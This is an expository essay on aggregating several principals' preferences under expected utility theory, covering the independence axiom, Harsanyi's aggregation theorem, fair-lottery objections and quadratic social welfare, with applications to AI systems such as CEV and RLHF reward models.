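# Combining the preferences of several principals or sub-agents, and when the result violates the independence axiom

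## Lotteries, expected utility and the independence axiom

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning the preferences of several parties into one choice. It arises when a single decision-maker acts on behalf of several people or bodies, called its principals, as a trustee does for a family of heirs or an AI system does for all its users. It also arises inside a decision-maker made up of sub-agents, which are parts with their own goals. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have worked on the problem largely with expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality". The theory's independence axiom conflicts with a common idea of fairness, which is that when two people want incompatible things, tossing a coin can be better than simply giving one of them their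 way.

Suppose an assistant serves two people, Ann and Ben, and has three options. Option A gives Ann all she wants and Ben nothing. Option B does roughly the reverse, and option C is a poor compromise. If Ann and Ben don't agree, both get 0, which is their disagreement point.

| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Option C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
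| Coin toss between A and B (expected) | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The assistant could pick A, pick B, settle for C, or toss a coin between A and B. The hard question is whether it may prefer the coin toss to either A or B.

### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1 on that outcome. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the example of a Mr. Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. The mixture pL + (1−p)M runs lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise, so if A is the Buick and B is the Cadillac, Mr. Smith faces the mixture ½A + ½B. Only the probabilities of the final outcomes matter, so a coin toss that leads either to A or to a second toss between A and B is the same as a lottery that gives A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼.

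The utilities in the table represent which gambles Ann and Ben would each accept, not how pleased they are. Ann's utility is 1 for A, her best option, and 0 for B, her worst. Her utility of 0.3 for C means that she is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B. Ben's utilities are 0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C. He is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 1/3 chance of B and a 2/3 chance of A, because a third of 0.9 is 0.3.

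Consumer theory uses "utility" in a weaker sense, and the essay *On The Independence Axiom* discusses the resulting confusion at length. In consumer theory, a utility function only ranks sure options, so squaring positive utilities doesn't change what it represents. In expected utility theory, squaring Ann's utilities would turn her 0.3 into 0.09 and describe someone with different preferences, who would give up C for a 10% chance of A.

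### The four axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that utilities of this kind follow from a few conditions on preferences between lotteries. In modern form there are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the decision-maker prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
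- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1−p)N is at least as good as pM + (1−p)N, for every N and every p above 0.

A decision-maker satisfies all four axioms exactly when some function u gives each outcome a number and the decision-maker ranks lotteries by the expected value of u, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

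With finitely many outcomes, the proof builds u the same way as Ann's 0.3. It gives the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For every outcome x in between, continuity supplies a probability u(x) such that x is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. The proof then takes any lottery and swaps each of its outcomes for the matching best-or-worst lottery. Independence guarantees that no swap changes how good the whole lottery is. After the swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the chance of the best one is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility, which is the expected utility. Independence also implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is better, so the decision-maker ranks lotteries by expected utility.

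Preference is then linear in probabilities. Writing U for the expected utility of a lottery,

U(pL + (1−p)M) = pU(L) + (1−p)U(M).

The expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of its two components' utilities, so a mixture can't be better than the better component. This also follows directly from the independence axiom, without a utility function. Suppose the assistant finds A at least as good as B. Mixing A half and half with A gives A, and mixing B half and half with A gives the coin toss between them, so by independence A is at least as good as the toss. If the assistant instead finds B at least as good as A, mixing each with B shows that B is at least as good as the toss. An assistant that ranks the toss strictly above both A and B therefore violates the axiom, whatever its reasons.

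Only the strict preference for the toss over both of its results, A and B, conflicts with expected utility theory. The assistant can consistently prefer the toss to C. It can also toss the coin to settle a tie. If it multiplies Ann's utility by 0.9 and Ben's by 1 and adds the two, then A, B and the toss all score 0.9, and it may choose any of them.

### Why anyone accepts independence

*The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) reconstructs the axiom's history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom in any of the three editions of their book. They assumed it implicitly by applying mixing to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which is legitimate only if replacing one lottery in a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture as good as before. The first published statements of the axiom, by Jacob Marschak and Nash, appeared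 in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the reason that most defenders of independence still give, which is that the two branches of a mixture are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right shoe, but nobody receives both branches of a coin toss, so neither branch can change the value of the other. Fishburn and Wakker also cite a case from the statistician Leonard Savage. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would. He should then buy it without knowing who will win. This argument is hard to reject for one person with one set of aims. With Ann and Ben, it amounts to claiming that Ben's lost chance doesn't matter once the coin has given Ann the prize, which supporters of fair lotteries deny.

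### The geometry

Every lottery over A, B and C can be drawn as a point in a triangle with those three outcomes at its corners. The coin toss is the midpoint of the side from A to B. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the decision-maker finds equally good. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) explains that under independence these curves are parallel straight lines, with only their slope left undetermined. They are straight because a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. They are parallel because mixing every lottery with the same N shrinks the triangle toward N without changing the direction of any line.

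Along any side of the triangle, then, value rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level. If the assistant adds the two utilities with equal weights, value rises from 0.9 at B through 0.95 at the toss to 1 at A. A strict preference for the toss requires value to peak between A and B, which straight lines cannot produce, whether or not they are parallel. The product of the two expected utilities, which Nash's bargaining rule maximizes in this case, does have such a peak, since it is 0 at both A and B and 0.225 at the toss.

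### A second condition with a similar name

Nash's paper contains another condition, now usually called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is easy to confuse with the independence axiom. It concerns the menu, the set of options available in one decision, and does not involve probabilities or mixtures. It requires that removing options that were not chosen does not change the choice. For example, if the assistant chooses the toss from a menu that includes C, it should still choose the toss when C is removed.

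Nash assumed the independence axiom for each bargainer's own preferences, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives for the bargain they strike. His rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because deleting losing options doesn't change which option has the highest product. But as a ranking of lotteries for the pair, it violates the independence axiom. Another rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 on the current menu and then adds them. This rule satisfies the independence axiom within any one menu but violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because deleting a rejected option can change the rescaling and therefore the choice.

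Statistical independence is a third notion, unrelated to the axiom. It relates events that can both happen, such as two separate coins landing heads, whereas the axiom concerns the branches of a lottery, only one of which can happen.

### Judging options for two people

Each option can be plotted as a point, with Ann's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible points at which neither can gain without the other losing. If the assistant may choose only sure outcomes, A, B and C all lie on the frontier. Lotteries make every point on the straight line from A to B feasible, and C then falls below the frontier, because a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B gives Ann the same 0.3 as C but gives Ben more, at 0.63. Nash therefore took the feasible set to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. He also remarked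 that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

Ex ante judgments are based on people's prospects before chance is resolved, and ex post judgments are based on the results afterwards. The toss gives Ann and Ben prospects of 0.5 and 0.45, but its result is unequal, either (1, 0) or (0, 0.9). C gives (0.3, 0.3) both before and after, so someone who cares about equal results may favor it. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, a group should prefer one lottery to another if every member expects to do better under it, so the group should prefer the toss to C. The principle does not rank the toss against A, because Ann expects to do worse under the toss and Ben expects to do better.

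To go further, most rules have to weigh Ann's gains against Ben's, and the theorem provides no way to do this. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Doubling all of Ben's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged, but it changes the totals from 1 for A and 0.9 for B to 1 for A and 1.8 for B. Setting each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0 would make A and B tie, but that is a further assumption about how to treat people, and their choices between lotteries don't require it. Adding utilities needs only a common unit, because moving Ben's zero adds the same amount to every option's total. A rule that depends on who is worse off also needs comparable levels.

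Kenneth Arrow thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* links to the neoclassical economics of his time. Many later theorists allow such comparisons, but they must base them on something other than the four axioms.

### People break the axiom too

Individuals violate independence even when they choose only for themselves. Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953. In a well-known version, most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing produces the second pair, so independence requires the same choice in both.

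Researchers disagree about how common this pattern is. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (*How common is the common-ratio effect?*, 2022) found it in 59% of 143 experimental designs and its reverse in about 10%. But random error can produce the pattern even in people whose underlying preferences obey the axiom. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024) therefore asked 900 participants for valuations as well as choices, and found no systematic preference of this kind. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, 2026) replied that valuations have biases too. They counted a violation only where the majority choice flips between the two pairs, and still found the Allais pattern in 41% of the 143 designs and the reverse in 7%.

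*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a study with 2,102 participants, provides the closest human parallel to the coin toss. One of its illustrations compares $27 for sure with a 90% chance of $35, then mixes the two into a lottery with a 90% chance of the sure $27 and a 10% chance of the gamble. Across much of the range of probabilities tested, participants on average favored such mixtures in a way that expected utility rules out. Each participant was choosing for one person, so fairness played no part, and the result does not directly support tossing a coin between Ann and Ben.

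People break other axioms more badly than independence. In the experiment by Dembo and colleagues, 85% of subjects departed further from consistent ordering, or from preferring better chances of better prizes, than they additionally departed from independence. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) examines whether people regard their violations as errors. It reanalyzes an experiment in which participants first chose rules for their own choices to follow and later saw where they had broken them. Participants tended to correct violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but there was no robust evidence that they did the same for the independence axiom, perhaps because violations that involve compound lotteries are harder to spot.

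### The question and the main answers

John Harsanyi argued that a decision-maker that acts for several people, or consists of several parts, should obey the independence axiom. He proved that if it does, and also respects unanimous preference, it must add up its members' utilities with fixed weights. A coin toss between A and B can then at best tie with the better of the two. Defenders of fair lotteries, and of rules such as Nash's, hold that the toss can be strictly better than either result, and they accept that this violates the axiom. Others reply that a group need not have a single preference ordering, so its members' preferences can stay separate. It is also a factual question which of these rules, if any, AI systems follow when they learn from many people's preferences or are built from many parts.

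## The case for adding up utilities

The main argument for the weighted-sum rule is a theorem whose assumptions don't involve addition. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that every member of a group obeys expected utility theory, that the group obeys it too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. From these assumptions he derived that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Most of his critics accept the mathematics but dispute whether a group should satisfy the assumptions and what the resulting numbers measure.

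### The aggregation theorem

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the result with three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

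Let uᵢ be any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for member i, and let W be one for the group. Then there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and c such that

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

or W = Σ wᵢuᵢ + c for short. The weights are the same for every lottery. The constant c adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects a choice.

Pareto indifference alone does not determine the signs of the weights. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, points out that a group that always minimized its members' total utility would satisfy this condition. Stronger Pareto conditions rule this out, as Mongin (1994) shows in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. If the group must find L at least as good as M whenever every member does, no weight needs to be negative. Strong Pareto also requires the group to strictly prefer L when every member finds L at least as good as M and at least one member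 strictly prefers it. All the weights can then be positive.

For given utility functions, the weights are unique only if the members' preferences differ enough. If Ann and Ben wanted exactly the same things, the group would want them too, and any split of the weight between Ann and Ben would fit the group's preferences.

### The proof

The proof has three steps, and the example of Ann and Ben is enough to show how each one works.

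The first step is to describe every lottery by the expected utilities it gives the members. The coin toss between A and B becomes the pair (0.5, 0.45). Different lotteries can have the same pair. Choosing option C for certain gives (0.3, 0.3), and so does a lottery with a 30% chance of A, a one-third chance of B and no agreement otherwise.

Second, apply Pareto indifference. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries with the same pair, so the group must be indifferent as well. The group's utility therefore depends on nothing but the pair. For some function f,

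W(L) = f(U₁(L), U₂(L)),

where U₁(L) and U₂(L) are Ann's and Ben's expected utilities.

Third, use mixtures. If L gives the pair x and M gives the pair y, then pL + (1−p)M gives px + (1−p)y, because each member's expected utility is linear in probabilities. The group obeys the same axioms, so its utility is linear too:

f(px + (1−p)y) = pf(x) + (1−p)f(y).

A function with this property on a convex set is affine, meaning it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each coordinate. Those multiples are the weights. The same steps work for any number of members.

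If the group's utility for no agreement is set at 0, we can calculate the weights in the example directly. Ann and Ben can get any feasible pair (x, y) from a lottery that gives A with probability x, B with probability y/0.9, and no agreement otherwise. The group's utility for the pair is then x·W(A) + (y/0.9)·W(B), which is a weighted sum of x and y with weights W(A) and W(B)/0.9. Once the group has decided how good A and B are, its utility for C is fixed, so it can't give C extra credit for treating Ann and Ben equally.

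Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build their proof around a comparison that illustrates this restriction. Two people each have a 50% chance of a good result. In one lottery, either both get it or neither does, while in the other, exactly one of them gets it. Each person's own prospects are the same in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between them. A group that prefers the first lottery because it avoids unequal outcomes therefore violates an assumption of the theorem.

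Hänni proves the theorem by contradiction. If W were not a weighted sum plus a constant, one could shift probability between outcomes so that every member's expected utility stayed the same but the group's changed. The group would then care about a shift to which every member was indifferent.

### Ann and Ben under the weighted-sum rule

With equal weights on the numbers in the table, A scores 1 and the assistant gives Ann everything. A and B tie if Ann's weight is 0.9 times Ben's, which is about 0.47 for Ann and 0.53 for Ben when the weights add up to 1.

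| Ann's weight : Ben's weight | A | B | C | Toss between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 : 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

C loses at any positive weights, because Ann and Ben both prefer the coin toss to it. Even when A and B tie, the assistant has no more reason to toss the coin than to pick Ann.

### Why a group should obey the axioms

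Requiring an assistant that has to choose between Ann and Ben to have consistent preferences is different from requiring Ann to have them about her own prospects. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may reasonably care about how fairly it shares out chances. Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article that welfare economists do not have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from the article's title. He thought that people who choose on behalf of others should meet, if anything, a higher standard of rationality than in their private affairs. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he calls the axioms "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions".

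He also gave a more technical reason. In a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite, he described expected utility theory as a direct consequence of the laws for multiplying and adding probabilities. If so, a group could not reasonably reject the theory. But this overstates the case, because those laws determine only how to simplify a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries. The disputed independence axiom is still needed to show that replacing one prize with an equally good one leaves the whole lottery equally good.

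A better argument starts from Harsanyi's individualism. He wanted the group's judgments to depend only on its members' interests, not on "the separate interests of a superindividual state". Suppose that Ben would mind losing without ever having had a chance. Then losing to Ann after a fair toss is a better outcome for him than losing outright, and his utilities should reflect this. The assistant may then choose the toss without violating any axiom, because the toss leads to a different outcome for Ben. If Ben doesn't mind, it is hard to say who would benefit from the toss. A defender of fair lotteries has to answer that fairness is a relation between people and can matter even if it benefits neither of them.

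### The impartial observer theorem

Harsanyi had already published a different argument in 1953, and he gave it the form of a theorem in 1977. Mongin warns that some readers confuse the two results. In this one, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being any member of the group, with that member's position and preferences. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, list what the theorem assumes:

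- The observer obeys the expected utility axioms when comparing lotteries over whose life to lead in which situation.
- One option is better for the group than another exactly when the observer prefers it, given an equal chance of being each member.
- The observer accepts each member's preferences as the guide to what being that member would be like.

The group's utility is then the average of the members' utilities,

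W = (1/n)(U₁ + … + Uₙ).

The equal weights come from the equal chances. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's view that these weights follow "without any additional ethical postulates".

This theorem gives a direct argument against preferring the toss. Suppose the observer thinks that being Ann under A is as good as being Ben under B, and that losing is equally bad for both. The observer already faces a fair lottery over who to be, so the chance of being the winner is 50% under A, under B, and under a coin toss between them.

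The impartial observer argument needs much stronger assumptions than the aggregation theorem. The observer has to compare Ann's life with Ben's, which the aggregation theorem doesn't require. Harsanyi acknowledged that the aggregation theorem rested on "much weaker – almost trivial – philosophical assumptions", though he thought it was less informative about morality. John Rawls also used choice behind a veil of ignorance, but he denied that people who don't know who they are should assign equal probabilities to each possibility, or maximize expected utility. He thought they would make the worst-off position as good as possible.

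Mongin and Pivato describe two further difficulties. First, an observer who has set aside even their own preferences may no longer be an identifiable person who can make a judgment. Second, if observers may use their own subjective probabilities, the weights need not be equal, and there will be as many rankings as observers. Even with equal probabilities, the observer needs some attitude to risk, and the theorem doesn't determine which one.

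### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities record which gambles a person would accept, and Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could measure how well someone's life is going. Harsanyi had answered an earlier version of this objection in 1977, arguing that if someone always chooses the policy that maximizes a fixed sum of people's utilities, it is a "camouflage operation" to refuse to call those utilities welfare.

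An example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk shows why the difference between utility and well-being matters. Suppose well-being comes in measurable units and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, two people have 5 units each. In another, one has 10 and the other has 0. Total well-being is 10 in both, but total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. A group that adds utilities with equal weights therefore prefers the equal outcome. This makes the group prioritarian rather than utilitarian, because it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

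Each person in this example is also averse to risk, preferring 5 units for sure to a coin toss for 10 or nothing. The theorem implies that a group that satisfies its assumptions and treats people alike is exactly as averse to inequality in well-being as its members are to risk in well-being.

John Weymark extended Sen's objection in 1991, arguing that preferences need not be represented by von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Cubing every expected utility leaves each person's ranking of lotteries unchanged, but the group's utility is then no longer a sum of the members' new utilities. On this view, the additive form reflects a choice about how to represent preferences.

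Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with a further theorem. Their classical utilitarian ranks sure outcomes by adding up an independent measure of each person's well-being, u*ᵢ. This measure and the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, uᵢ, need only rank sure outcomes in the same order, so one could be the square root of the other. The key assumption is that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while obeying the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

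Harsanyi's theorem now applies to the utilitarian's own ranking, which must follow a weighted sum of the uᵢ. But it also follows the plain sum of the u*ᵢ. Some increasing function f must therefore turn one sum into the other:

f(u*₁ + … + u*ₙ) = b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ.

Each uᵢ is an increasing function of u*ᵢ. If well-being levels can vary continuously and independently enough across people, the equation holds only when all these functions are straight lines. This rules out the square root. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility then measures well-being, up to a choice of zero and unit, so any other group that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions must maximize a weighted sum of well-being.

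This shows that the theorem is relevant to utilitarianism, but the argument depends heavily on its key assumption. That assumption can hold only if everyone is neutral about risks to their own well-being, and willing to toss a coin for double or nothing. A utilitarian who thinks that Ann may sensibly be more cautious than that has to reject it. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian theorist would, and they think that questioning the expected utility axioms or the Pareto principle is a more serious way to avoid the conclusion. Their result also does not make the weights equal.

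In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before the 1940s, words like "well-being" had no definite numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as good" was unclear, just as "twice the size" is unclear for a box because it could mean twice the height or twice the volume. If so, Sen's independent quantity never existed, and Harsanyi was entitled to choose a scale. This seems right about much ordinary talk of well-being, though it makes Harsanyi's conclusion partly a matter of definition.

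The outcome of this debate matters to utilitarians, but whatever the utilities measure, a group that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions can't strictly prefer the coin toss to both A and B. Weymark's change of notation alters the numbers without changing any choice.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem shows that weights exist but not what they should be. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Ann's weight is how good it is, on the group's scale, for her to get her best result while Ben gets his worst. Setting the weights therefore requires the judgment between Ann and Ben that the theorem seemed to make unnecessary. And since each person's unit is arbitrary, "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has put Ann and Ben on a common scale.

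One way to do this is to start from comparable levels of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also assume impartiality, which means that an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if people trade places and take on each other's levels of well-being. Together with the theorem, this implies that the group can use the same utility function for everyone and add the results. This approach works only if there are facts about when one person is as well off as another.

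Sen also objected that Harsanyi took one fixed set of preferences as given, so the weights could change whenever somebody's preferences changed. A rule that reduced Ann's weight each time she wanted something new would not be utilitarian in any ordinary sense. Mongin therefore proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utilities and uses the same weights for all of them. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, add an anonymity condition, under which swapping two people's utilities makes no difference to the group, and this makes the weights equal. But anonymity is reasonable only if the utilities entering the rule are already on a common scale.

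Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. This puts everyone on a common scale without using any facts about well-being. Edi Karni, Uzi Segal, and Amrita Dhillon with Jean-François Mertens derived versions of the rule from axioms around 2000. Ann's utilities already run from 0 to 1. Dividing Ben's by 0.9 raises his utility for B to 1 and for C to 1/3. A and B then tie with a total of 1, C totals about 0.63, and the assistant may pick A, pick B or toss a coin.

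This method prevents anyone from gaining influence by having, or claiming to have, stronger feelings than everyone else. But it also ignores real differences in what people have at stake. Someone who simply prefers one of two desserts gets the same utility range as someone with a dangerous allergy to one of them.

The result also depends on which outcomes set the range. Suppose a fourth option would leave Ann at −1 and Ben at 0. Nobody would choose it, but including it stretches Ann's scale, so her utility for B rises from 0 to 0.5 while A stays at 1. B now totals 1.5 against 1 for A, so adding an option that is terrible for Ann makes Ben win. Rescaling on each menu therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Fixing the range in advance, over all the outcomes that could arise, removes the problem but requires agreement on what to include.

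### The theorem as an argument about AI

The essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The essay argues that such an AI should scale people's utilities in some agreed way and add them up, because under any other rule the AI could make a choice that is worse for everyone.

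The essay replaces Pareto indifference with two conditions that are harder to reject: if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the AI, and there is at least one pair of options, A and B, such that everyone prefers A to B. Pareto indifference then follows. If everyone is indifferent between X and Y, then everyone prefers X mixed with a tiny chance of A to Y mixed with the same chance of B. The AI must share this preference however tiny the chance is, so by continuity it can't strictly prefer Y to X. Swapping X and Y shows that it can't strictly prefer X to Y either.

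Ann and Ben's assistant shows the danger that the essay describes. Suppose that, to favor equal results, it maximizes the expected value of their total utility minus half the gap between their utilities. A then scores 0.5, B 0.45 and C 0.6. The coin toss between A and B scores 0.475, the average of their scores. The assistant therefore picks C, although Ann and Ben would both prefer the coin toss.

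This is a strong argument against one way of building equality into an AI, but the essay goes too far in extending the warning to every alternative. The theorem excludes other rules only for an AI that obeys the expected utility axioms. Nash's product rule never ranks a lottery above one that gives everyone a larger expected gain. It avoids the disaster by violating independence. So the designer must add utilities, override unanimous preferences in some cases, or give up an axiom.

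A commenter on the essay gave an example where giving up the axiom looks reasonable. One agent wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off than fighting would have to choose something like a 50–50 lottery over either certain result, but no expected utility maximizer can strictly prefer the lottery to both. Another participant replied that the agents could toss a coin first and then build an AI that maximizes the winner's utility. The commenter agreed that this would technically work but said that preferences that can only be carried out this way are not expected utility preferences. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle whether the AI itself ever needs to have them.

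The essay also assumes a fixed population with coherent preferences and, in effect, shared probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that the theorem does not extend well to people with different beliefs.

Hänni lists an AI acting for many humans among the theorem's possible uses, along with families, states, and a person torn between moral theories. He is more cautious about sub-agents, because the whole may have preferences that it does not hold on behalf of any of its parts. He thinks this is likely for a human mind. Pareto indifference would then fail, so the theorem would not apply.

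More recent work uses Harsanyi's theorem to choose a training target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and a language model learns to produce answers with a high reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite the theorem to argue that the reward should match the average utility of all users. They show that the reward fitted by the standard method can be far from this average.

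In their example, 70% of users gain 1 unit of utility from a new option and the other 30% lose M units. If M is 3, the new option lowers average utility by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. But comparisons mainly reflect how many people prefer an option, and only weakly how much they care. Under the usual model of noisy choice, about 53% of comparisons favor the new option, and the figure stays above 51% however large M becomes. The standard method therefore gives the new option the higher reward.

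Aouad and colleagues propose a different method for fitting the reward model, one that counts only how often the model's favored answer matches the user's choice. They prove that the resulting model ranks answers by average utility if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with personas based on real users, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not fix the example with the 70% majority, because preferences there are far from symmetric and the new option still wins most comparisons.

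The reward model puts users' utilities on a common scale by assuming that everyone's choices are equally random. It therefore treats a user who picks the same answer every time as caring more than one who wavers. Harsanyi's utilities come from preferences between lotteries, but these users compare only individual answers, so his theorem doesn't show that the reward model's utilities are the right ones to add.

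## The case for fair lotteries

Diamond's 1967 comment on Harsanyi's theorem is still the standard source for an example of a coin toss that is better than either of its results. Ann and Ben now have equal claims to one indivisible good. Each gets a utility of 1 with the good and 0 without it. Option A gives it to Ann and option B gives it to Ben. Since their claims are equal, A and B are equally good. Diamond thought a fair coin toss between them is better than either, because only the toss gives both people a chance. Amartya Sen made the same objection to Harsanyi in 1970.

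Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, since only some such method puts people with equal rights "upon an equal footing", and that a lottery guards against partiality. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, mentions that a fair draft may also improve recruits' morale.

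Preferring a lottery for its practical benefits doesn't violate the independence axiom. An army with better morale is a different outcome, and an expected utility maximizer can prefer it. Diamond made the stronger claim that the toss is better even if everything that happens after it is the same as it would have been without it.

### Where the axiom breaks

Independence rules out Diamond's preference by the same argument as for the original options. A is at least as good as B, so ½A + ½A, which is A, must be at least as good as ½B + ½A, which is the coin toss.

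These two mixtures differ in only one branch, where Ann gets the good in the first mixture and Ben gets it in the second. Ann wins in the other branch of both mixtures, so this branch is the only one in which Ben could win. Its value therefore depends on what happens in the other branch. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that one branch's value can't depend on the other, because nobody receives both. Diamond's supporters can agree that nobody receives both and still point out that, before the coin lands, both branches are part of how the group is treating Ben.

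### Chances and results

A coin toss makes people's chances more equal without making the result more equal. The table compares it with the lottery from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example in which both people win or neither does, which would need a second unit of the good:

| | Ann's chance | Ben's chance | Who ends up with the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100% | 0% | Ann |
| Coin toss between A and B | 50% | 50% | Exactly one of them |
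| Both or neither | 50% | 50% | Both, or neither |

Someone who cares only about equal results is indifferent between A and the toss, because each always leaves one person with the good and the other without, and would prefer "both or neither". Someone who cares only about equal chances prefers the toss to A and is indifferent between the last two rows.

These two concerns conflict with different assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem. A group that prefers "both or neither" to the toss violates Pareto indifference but can still obey independence. A group with Diamond's preference must violate independence, but it can respect Pareto indifference because its ranking can depend on Ann's and Ben's expected utilities alone.

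### Quadratic social welfare

Epstein and Segal worked out what a group's preferences could look like if it shared Diamond's view. They keep expected utility theory for each member, and they keep continuity and the strong Pareto principle for the group. In place of the group's independence axiom they put two conditions:

- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between L and M, it is also indifferent between pL + (1−p)M and (1−p)L + pM.
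- Randomization preference: if the group is indifferent between L and M, but one member strictly prefers L and another strictly prefers M, then the group strictly prefers ½L + ½M to both.

Mixture symmetry follows from independence but is much weaker. It comes from earlier work on individual choice, *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (1991), in which Chew, Epstein and Segal describe it as weaker even than betweenness, the condition that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. Betweenness allows indifference curves that aren't parallel but requires them to be straight, so it would still rule out Diamond's preference.

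Epstein and Segal prove that a group meets all these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities,

W = ΣᵢΣⱼ aᵢⱼUᵢUⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢUᵢ,

that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means that if two different combinations of utilities are equally good, the point halfway between them is better than either.

One direction of the proof is short. If W is quadratic, then for any two combinations of utilities x and y,

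W(px + (1−p)y) − W((1−p)x + py) = (2p − 1)[W(x) − W(y)].

When x and y are equally good, the right-hand side is zero, which gives mixture symmetry. Strict quasi-concavity then gives the preference for randomizing.

Their main example treats all members alike. For two people it is

W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂, with λ at least 0 and below 1.

If λ were 1, W would be (U₁ + U₂)², which ranks options in the same order as the sum of the utilities. At λ = 0, W ranks them by the product of the two utilities, as Nash's rule does when both people get a utility of 0 if they fail to agree.

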